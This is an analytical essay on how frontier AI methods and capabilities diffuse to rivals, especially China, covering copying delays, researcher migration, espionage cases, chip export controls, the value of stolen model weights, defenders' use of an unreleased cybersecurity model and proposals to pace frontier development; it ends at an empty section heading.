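In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier distinguished four ways models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread up to 2022. In open publication, the developer releases the model, code or method. In replication, another team trains a model of the same design from scratch and comes within 2 per cent of the original's scores. In incremental research, a team makes a small change to a known method and gets an equal or better result. In multiple discovery, two teams have the same idea independently.

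Most early models like GPT-3 came from incremental research. Cottier found little sign that developers had made the same discoveries independently. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, other developers would have needed about six more months (with a range of one to 18) to learn what such a model could do or how to predict the gains from scale.

A public demonstration also helps rivals. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up efforts to copy it more than any other factor, including donated compute and free training software. Published datasets, tools and smaller models make it easier to rebuild a large closed model, a process Cottier calls a diffusion cascade.

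Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about them in 2025. The experts thought that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit people inside a company, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events. An overheard phone call could give away an idea as compact as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from a product. Anyone using o1 could see that it reasoned at length, but users may not be able to detect a more efficient training method.

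### How long copying takes

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, and according to Cottier they lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful. The main obstacle for other developers was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of experienced staff.

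Copying GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial runs and failed experiments, while Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Newer chips accounted for a good part of the saving, and public software and know-how for some of the rest. Money could partly replace expertise. With about $10 million for compute, a developer needed only about four people with two years' experience between them, but with $2 million it needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

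AlphaFold 2 is a better example of copying from a rough description. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, and by Epoch AI's estimate it used about half as much compute. Knowing the broad design was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's performance, and the details that were still unpublished probably explain much of the ten-point gap.

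Chinese developers have supplied most of the newer cases:

| What spread | First shown | Copied or matched by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's general ability | May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 itself | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | About 7 months |
| o1's reasoning | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
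| GPT-5's scores on reasoning tests | August 2025 | DeepSeek's V3.2, December 2025 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Mythos's skill at writing attacks, on one test | April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | A little over 4 months |

DeepSeek had published its attention method, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic revealed much less about how they trained GPT-5 and Mythos. Yet the delay was between four and five months in all three cases. Learning the method may therefore account for less of the delay than building and training the model. Epoch AI points out that a company that knew on release day exactly how to reproduce a new model would still need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader moved further ahead.

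A rival that matched a model's scores in the table has not necessarily learned its methods, and distillation may have helped it catch up. The table also includes only successes, so it leaves out ideas that rivals failed to copy or never heard about.

Companies with plenty of compute may copy faster. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. That is hearsay, but it is plausible because Anthropic already had a strong base model and many chips.

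The delays would look longer if we counted from when a company had the idea. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI was already working on o1 in November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. Buck heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method. R1 came 14 months after November 2023, and four months after the public demonstration of o1. Secrecy about ideas can therefore work, at least for a while.

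Other secrets lasted only until another lab made them public. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Cottier estimated that following them cut the compute cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third.

Buck guesses that, for safety research, working inside a leading company would now be about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future, and doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce". But Buck talks to the companies' researchers all the time, and a laboratory in Beijing presumably hears less from them. Buck also concedes that distillation makes open-weight developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. Secrecy may increase if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models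 quickly.

### Where Chinese researchers train and work

Researchers also take unwritten know-how with them when they move. If Chinese laboratories depended mainly on people returning from America, immigration and hiring policy could slow them considerably. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to trace where the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers had studied or worked. They extended the study to seven papers in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution.

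| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American experience had spent only a year in the United States. In the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading researchers by itself, and that American universities train others who then leave.

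The data has serious weaknesses. The first study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells, which suggests that OpenAlex confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. In *Significant errors in author information*, a thread on OpenAlex's mailing list, someone replied to a team that relied on author records that it was "right not to trust the data." Such confusion would mostly exaggerate foreign experience, because it adds other people's careers to an author's record. But someone who took a degree abroad without publishing there would appear to have trained only in China. DeepSeek's author lists also include people who labelled data or worked in business and compliance. They account for 47 of the 197 names on the V3 paper. So the finding that about half never left China is plausible but rough.

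A sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will naturally turn up people who live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started instead with Chinese researchers in the United States. Sheehan followed 100 who worked at American organisations and had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. KrASIA also cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

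Both studies can be right because most Chinese researchers who build careers in America stay there, while DeepSeek hires mainly from the much larger group who never left China or went abroad only briefly. Returning staff are therefore probably a small part of China's AI workforce, though one person who knows a valuable method can teach it to a whole team.

Higher pay is one reason researchers stay at American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Lohn told Congress's U.S.-China commission that Beijing has used both inducements, such as the Thousand Talents programme, and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and that American policies have driven some foreign talent away.

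Some prominent researchers have moved from American to Chinese companies. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits protect Chinese secrets, but they also keep Chinese researchers away from conversations in which they might learn American ones. Even so, The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) found that researchers in the two countries were still working together.

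### Known thefts of secrets, chip designs and data

Toner described three cases to the Senate, each involving a different kind of asset. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024.

In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, guilty of taking large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips. Stolen chip designs are of little use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

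In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models. Such data is easier to use than a chip design, because any developer with a good base model could begin post-training on it without building a factory or working out an unfamiliar method.

These thefts show that attackers can obtain secrets, but Toner does not link any of the thefts to a particular Chinese model, so they do not show how many months the secrets saved anyone.

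Lohn expects theft of know-how to become easier. Blueprints are of limited use to a thief without the experience of the engineers who run the machines. But companies are now putting their working knowledge into a form AI agents can read, so thieves will be able to copy more of that experience as files.

### Ideas flow both ways

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copying could make up for that gap only if it helped the poorer companies much more than the richer ones. But the leading American companies also read academic papers, study open models and hire from universities and smaller laboratories. Many of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

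American developers use Chinese open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that Chinese and American developers took up new open models from both countries at similar rates just after release, though American use levelled off sooner. Researchers in the two countries engage with Chinese open models about equally, but the study found far fewer signs of those models in formal commercial settings in the United States. Lohn says major American companies do use them, partly because running the models on their own servers keeps sensitive data in-house.

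A rough calculation supports Epoch AI's argument. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods about 27 months ahead of the leader's to match its performance. If the rival instead copies the leader's methods four months late, its compute is equivalent to about 7 per cent of the leader's. If secrecy stretched that delay to a year, the figure would fall to 3.5 per cent, the same effect as taking away half the rival's chips.

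Rapid growth at the frontier may explain why a company with much less compute is only months behind. The compute behind frontier training runs has also grown about fivefold a year, and together with better methods this has raised the frontier's effective compute about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months. A rival with the same ideas and a tenth of the compute would therefore trail by about ten months, and distillation or a focus on fewer skills could shorten that to the four to eight months that testers usually measure. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how each company divides its compute. Epoch AI does not rule out that another breakthrough like reasoning models could let a company with less compute catch up.

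### Guarding weights when ideas leak

A company can partly protect its ideas, though it can't confine them to a few servers as it can its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for ideas. The lower levels impose little burden and include sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it and taking more care when employees leave. At the top level, staff could work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved sites, would face travel restrictions and might live on the premises. The experts largely agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

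Strict security is therefore most practical for weights, but other assets are worth guarding too. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some ideas more valuable than any single model. OpenAI's ten months of silence about o1 delayed competitors for longer than DeepSeek then took to match it. Light precautions for ideas make sense even if the strictest ones don't.

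Leaks of ideas are weak evidence that weights will leak too. But they make guarding weights less useful if the rival has plenty of chips and learns the methods while the leader is still training. The rival can then train its own model at the same time and finish soon after the leader, so stealing the weights would save it very little time.

A rival with few chips could learn every method and still lack the computing power for the training run, so stolen weights would help it far more. Chinese laboratories are somewhere in between. Suppose one of them learns all the methods on the day the leader finishes a model and needs three months to train its own. If it stole the weights that day and adapted them in a month, theft would save it two months. If the methods stayed secret for another four months, theft would save it six.

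Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a company that spends heavily on hiding its ideas needs to guard its weights at least as well. A company that cannot keep its ideas secret still has reason to guard its weights, especially against states and criminal groups that could not afford to train the model themselves.

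## Compute and the value of stolen weights

A rival that knows every method still needs chips, both to train a model and to run it. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls raise the value of stolen weights, because the weights contain the results of training that a rival short of chips could not do itself. They also lower it, because a rival with few chips can run only a few copies of the model.

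### Training a model and running it

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. A rival with 10,000 chips of the same kind would need 900 days for the same run. If it steals the weights, it has no training to do and can run the model from day one. (These are invented round numbers.)

The rival could finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. If the compute needed keeps halving about every eight months, a rival that waited 11 months would need only about 39 per cent of the original amount, and its run would take another 11 and a half months. It would have an equal model after about 22 months instead of 30, but theft would still save it nearly two years.

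Distillation also saves compute, but Anthropic argues that a company needs a minimum amount to distill effectively. Only theft skips the training run altogether.

A rival that steals the weights still needs chips to run the model. If each running copy needs 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, a rival with 10,000 chips can run about 156 copies, while an owner of a million chips can run 15,625. The rival would also have to take those chips from its own research and customers.

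For some jobs 156 copies are plenty. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. If one copy processed 10,000 tokens a second (another invented figure), an attempt that used all 100 million would take just under three hours, and 156 copies could make about 1,300 such attempts a day. That would be a great help to an intelligence service. But 156 copies would be of very little use to a country that wanted the model to do office work for millions of people.

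A shortage of chips for inference would limit a rival's use of a stolen model just as it would limit its use of a model it had trained itself. The shortage therefore doesn't shorten the head start the rival gains from theft, but it makes each month of that head start less valuable.

### How much compute each country has

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that it will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that also puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, with a projected 2 per cent in 2027.

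Other estimates compare whole countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's and reports the Institute for Progress think tank's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Somala and Bye | Nvidia's output and Huawei's | About 25 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | All American and Chinese compute | 10 to 1 |
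| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, with smuggling | 10 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips | About 2 to 1 |
| Anthropic | American and Chinese compute, if Washington tightened its controls | About 11 to 1 |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, China has about 9 per cent of the two countries' combined compute. The drop in the ratio from 31 to 10 implies that smuggled chips would supply about two-thirds of what China adds in a year. That share is a guess because nobody can count smuggled chips well, but it suggests that enforcement matters as much as the wording of the rules.

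One estimate of the American lead in AI chips is probably too high. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designers probably had 100 times as many made. That would be a gap of about 400 to one in total computing power. But if Nvidia's chips are four times as capable as Huawei's and the total computing power it produces is 25 times as large, Nvidia makes only about six times as many chips.

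China has plenty of AI chips of some kind. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports that suppliers shipped about 2 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, 86 per cent more. Nvidia's were presumably mostly weaker models, because the count excludes its most advanced chips. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market. So Chinese chips are already easing the shortage for running models, but the largest training runs still depend on Nvidia.

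Chhabra told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China therefore has the electricity to run less efficient chips, as long as it has enough of them.

### Legal sales

Chhabra also urged the senators to oppose sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip from its older Hopper generation. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, loosened its rules and began deciding case by case whether to license chips of the H200's class for China. Exporters had to show that the chips' total computing performance would not exceed half that of the chips they shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They also had to describe how buyers would keep military users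 from reaching the chips remotely.

Beijing turned out to limit shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China more than Washington did. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent receive a limited number. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

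Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. A company with all of them could run 1,250 copies of a model that needs 64 chips, or finish the 9-million-chip-day run in about 16 weeks. One quarter's sales could therefore substantially change one company's position, though several buyers probably shared the chips.

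### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips the United States bans from sale to China.

Chinese companies have been able to rent restricted chips more easily than smuggle them. American law controlled chip sales but not remote access, so a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump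 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Its former head reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The United States had already closed part of this route in November 2023, when it began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre that someone else owned. The November rule (BIS, 2026) aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,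 but exempts many American-owned buyers.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some of that loss would come from customers with no Chinese connection. But licensed chip sales to China of $2.4 billion a quarter would have brought in only $9.6 billion a year, so the overseas route was probably larger than the licensed one.

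Anthropic reports that leaders of the top Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind and blame export controls. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Executives who want to buy those chips have a reason to stress the chip shortage, and Chinese officials who call the controls futile have a reason to play it down. The companies' behaviour is better evidence than either group's statements, because they would not rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones at a premium if domestic chips met their needs.

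### Controls on chips for running models

Ryan Greenblatt, who expects thieves to get several of the most important models, argues in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that once the US and China have the same model, compute will matter more than how quickly each adapts it or how well each uses it. He therefore considers export controls particularly important, but only if they cover the chips that run models. Controls that just prevent large training runs would do little against a country that can steal a model instead of training one.

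The November rule partly meets this standard. BIS said it aimed to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, but its limit applies to any use of the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200-class chip rates below 21,000 units, so a data centre could offer Chinese customers at least 570 of them without a licence. That is enough to run eight copies of a model that needs 64 chips per copy, but far too few to train a frontier model.

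But a state is unlikely to run stolen weights in a rented data centre in Malaysia, where the owner or a foreign intelligence service might find them. It would run them at home, on Chinese chips or American ones it already has. The rule therefore hampers Chinese companies' training more than it hampers a thief. It makes theft more attractive, because those companies take longer to match an American model while most of the capacity for running a stolen one is unaffected.

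BIS also used the November rule to formally remove an export control on model weights. The Biden administration had created the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. A control on legal exports would not have stopped a thief, so protecting the weights is still mainly the companies' job.

### Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead

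Anthropic's paper *2028*, from May 2026, describes two scenarios. In one, the American government stops smuggling and offshore access, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028. In the other, the government does not take these steps, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and that the chance to secure it may not last long.

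Past growth at the frontier gives a rough check on this range. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or about fifteenfold with better methods included. A rival with an eleventh of the leader's compute would trail by about 11 months if it learned every new method immediately, and by about 18 months if it gained nothing from better methods. With a twenty-fifth, the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia, the lag would be about 14 months in the first case and 24 in the second. The Astral Codex Ten rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, comes from similar reasoning.

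The top of Anthropic's range is therefore realistic only if Chinese companies have little more compute than Huawei can supply and learn almost nothing from American methods. That is unlikely, because new methods have been reaching them within months. A lead of about a year is more plausible, though it still depends on much better enforcement than before. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls.

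The forecast leaves out weight theft. The paper's recommendations cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and none would prevent theft. Without better security at the companies, a single theft could erase even a 24-month lead.

### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that restrictions push China to build the chips it would otherwise buy. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, expects controls will not stop China from developing advanced chip manufacturing in the long run, given its resources and talent. China's Huawei is due to release its Ascend 960 chips in 2027 and has developed its own memory and large clusters to make up for weaker individual chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

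Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls did not prompt them. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has long wanted to be independent of foreign technology, and would use American chips while developing its own. Recent events support the view that Beijing does not need American controls to motivate it. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing refused most deliveries, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News.

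The controls also cover chipmaking machines. Advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot legally obtain them. A ban on finished chips may give Huawei more customers, but restrictions on the machines limit how many chips it can supply. China also struggles to make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. For these reasons, Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, though they expect its products to improve substantially.

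Anthropic's forecast that Huawei will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2027 may be too pessimistic about Huawei. For that percentage to halve in a year, Nvidia's output would have to multiply by twice as much as Huawei's. If Huawei's output kept growing by 86 per cent a year, as its shipments in China recently did, Nvidia would have to nearly quadruple its own. In September Huawei also presented a faster version of the plan that such forecasts are based on.

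Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive. DeepSeek's work gives this some support, but American researchers are also trying hard to save compute, and finding better methods takes experiments that use chips. Another worry is that too large a lead would push Beijing to make chips its top priority. Astral Codex Ten rejects this as too clever, since it means keeping the lead small now to make it larger later. The worry applies better to espionage, because a government can move spies to a new target within months, while building a chip industry takes a decade or more.

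### When theft beats replication

A rival with a tenth as many chips takes ten times as long to train its own model but can run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen one, so the two effects on the value of stolen weights can cancel out. Suppose the rival starts training when the developer finishes, and theft and adaptation together take 60 days. A rival with 10,000 chips could then run 156 stolen copies for 840 days before its own model was ready, or about 131,000 copy-days. A rival with 1,000 chips could run 15 copies for 8,940 days, or about 134,000 copy-days.

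In practice a stolen model does not stay useful for 24 years. Suppose that someone publishes the weights of an equal model after one year. The rival then gains nothing from the theft after that, and the number of chips matters a great deal:

| Rival's chips | Days to train its own model | Copies it can run | Copy-days gained by theft within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 15 | About 4,600 |
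| 10,000 | 900 | 156 | About 47,600 |
| 25,000 | 360 | 390 | 117,000 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 1,562 | About 46,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 15,625 | 0 |

Theft is most useful to a rival in the middle, with too few chips to train an equal model quickly but enough to run many copies. A rival with a million chips barely needs to steal. One with 1,000 chips could not train an equal model, and could do little with a stolen one except small jobs. The table leaves out better methods, which would shorten training times, and it assumes that all copies are equally valuable. For finding a single flaw in an important program, the first 15 copies may be worth more than the next thousand.

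China as a whole has enough chips to use stolen weights. The 2 million accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026 could run about 7,800 copies of a model that needs 64 top American chips per copy, even if it took four of them to do the work of one top chip. Most of these accelerators are already in use, but a government could take over a few hundred for a hacking operation. Export controls therefore do little to stop a Chinese intelligence agency from using a stolen model. They protect best against uses that need huge numbers of copies, such as automating much of the economy or running research at the scale of a leading American company.

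Partly effective controls could even increase the damage from theft. In the table, a rival with 100,000 chips gains about 47,000 copy-days by stealing the weights, while one with 25,000 chips gains 117,000. A rival with only 1,000 chips gains less than 5,000, but no likely policy would reduce China's compute that far. Controls that slow training without making inference scarce therefore give a company more reason to protect the weights of a model China could not soon train for itself.

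## What a lead of a few months is worth

Companies guard weights and governments restrict chips to keep rivals some months behind. The value of those months depends on how people use them. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not make generally available.

### What defenders did with Mythos

Mythos is a general-purpose model, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company then gave about 50 partner organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

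By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the slow part of software security used to be finding flaws, but had become checking, reporting and fixing them. In June, the company invited about 150 more organisations to join the project (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

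Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and only 97, about 6 per cent, were confirmed as fixed. Many of the reports were probably only days or weeks old, so the share fixed should rise, but six weeks was clearly not enough time to fix most of the flaws.

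Writing a fix for a software flaw is often easier than installing it. Lohn points out that some systems cannot easily be shut down or restarted, and that fixes occasionally crash the computers they are installed on. Some maintainers have stopped paying outsiders to report flaws because they cannot handle the volume of reports.

A published fix also helps attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the period when a fix is public but many machines still lack it. Attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes this faster. Lohn therefore warns that an American lead in finding flaws could inadvertently arm America's adversaries. A rival can attack people who update slowly without having Mythos or its weights.

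Researchers who find a flaw customarily give the software's maker 90 days before they publish it. That period ended on 6 July for flaws reported on the day Mythos was announced, and on 20 August for those reported on 22 May. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos at writing attacks, but in mid-August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on one test of that skill. GLM-5.3's weights were public about two weeks later. Defenders therefore had a little over four months after the announcement before a Chinese company had comparable ability on that test, and nearly five before anyone could download the model.

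### Adaptation buffers

Defenders had what Toner in 2025 called an "adaptation buffer", the time before a dangerous new ability becomes widely available. Judging by that one test, the buffer after Mythos was nearly five months for attack writing.

Theft ends the buffer for one attacker, and defenders may not notice, whereas an open release ends it for everyone on a known date. A spy who stole Mythos on 7 April and needed a month to adapt it could have started searching for flaws in early May, when defenders had fixed very few of them.

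The benefit of delaying a theft depends on how fast defenders work. The table shows what share of a stock of known flaws would still be open when an attacker begins, for two invented rates of repair:

| Speed of repair | Prompt theft, in use after 1 month | Theft delayed by 3 months, in use after 4 | Open release after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the remaining flaws every 2 months | 71% | 25% | 18% |
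| Half the remaining flaws every 12 months | 94% | 79% | 75% |

If defenders work quickly, a three-month delay in the theft lets them fix another 46 per cent of the flaws before the thief can exploit them, compared with only 15 per cent if they work slowly. Delaying theft therefore helps more when repairs are fast.

Even fast repair may not protect a particular target, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. At the faster rate, a system that started with three flaws has a 97 per cent chance of still having at least one open after a month, and a 58 per cent chance after four months. If it started with ten, the chance after four months is still 94 per cent. A lead of a few months can make attacks harder and rarer, but it will not make badly maintained systems safe.

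Withholding a model also gives spies a reason to steal it, however far behind they are, because they want to know what it can do. The Cipher Brief raised the concern that thieves might come to know more about unreleased American models than American officials did. Lohn slightly overstated the case in saying that theft was China's only way to find out what Mythos could do. Anthropic published technical details of some of the flaws, and by the summer up to 200 organisations could use the model, so a spy inside one of them might learn a good deal without the weights. But someone else's access is a poor substitute for unlimited private testing, especially for an agency that wants to know which of its own methods the model would expose.

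### Slowing down for safety

A lead could also give companies time to make their models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argues that an extra year or two of work now on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan would put independent evaluators inside companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

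*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. By that rule, a four-month lead allows at most four months of caution, and a theft could eliminate most of that time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can take it overnight by distilling models or by stealing weights or secrets. Parrack favours a slower pace partly because it would give companies time to improve their security.

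*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts, as Greenblatt and Larsen do, that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, so Amodei's rule may be too strict. If half of a rival's progress depended on American advances, a four-month American standstill would shorten the lead by only about two months, instead of the full four if the rival's progress were fully independent.

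In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that applying such a wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

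A developer can fit a wait of 60 to 90 days within a lead of four to eight months, but this relies on the weights staying secure, because a thief would not have to wait. If stealing and adapting the model took two months, the thief could start using it for its own research while the developer was still waiting, though probably with far fewer chips.

An extra year or two is longer than the present lead. It would use up all or most of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States could gain by 2028. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

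### Whether a lead makes companies cautious

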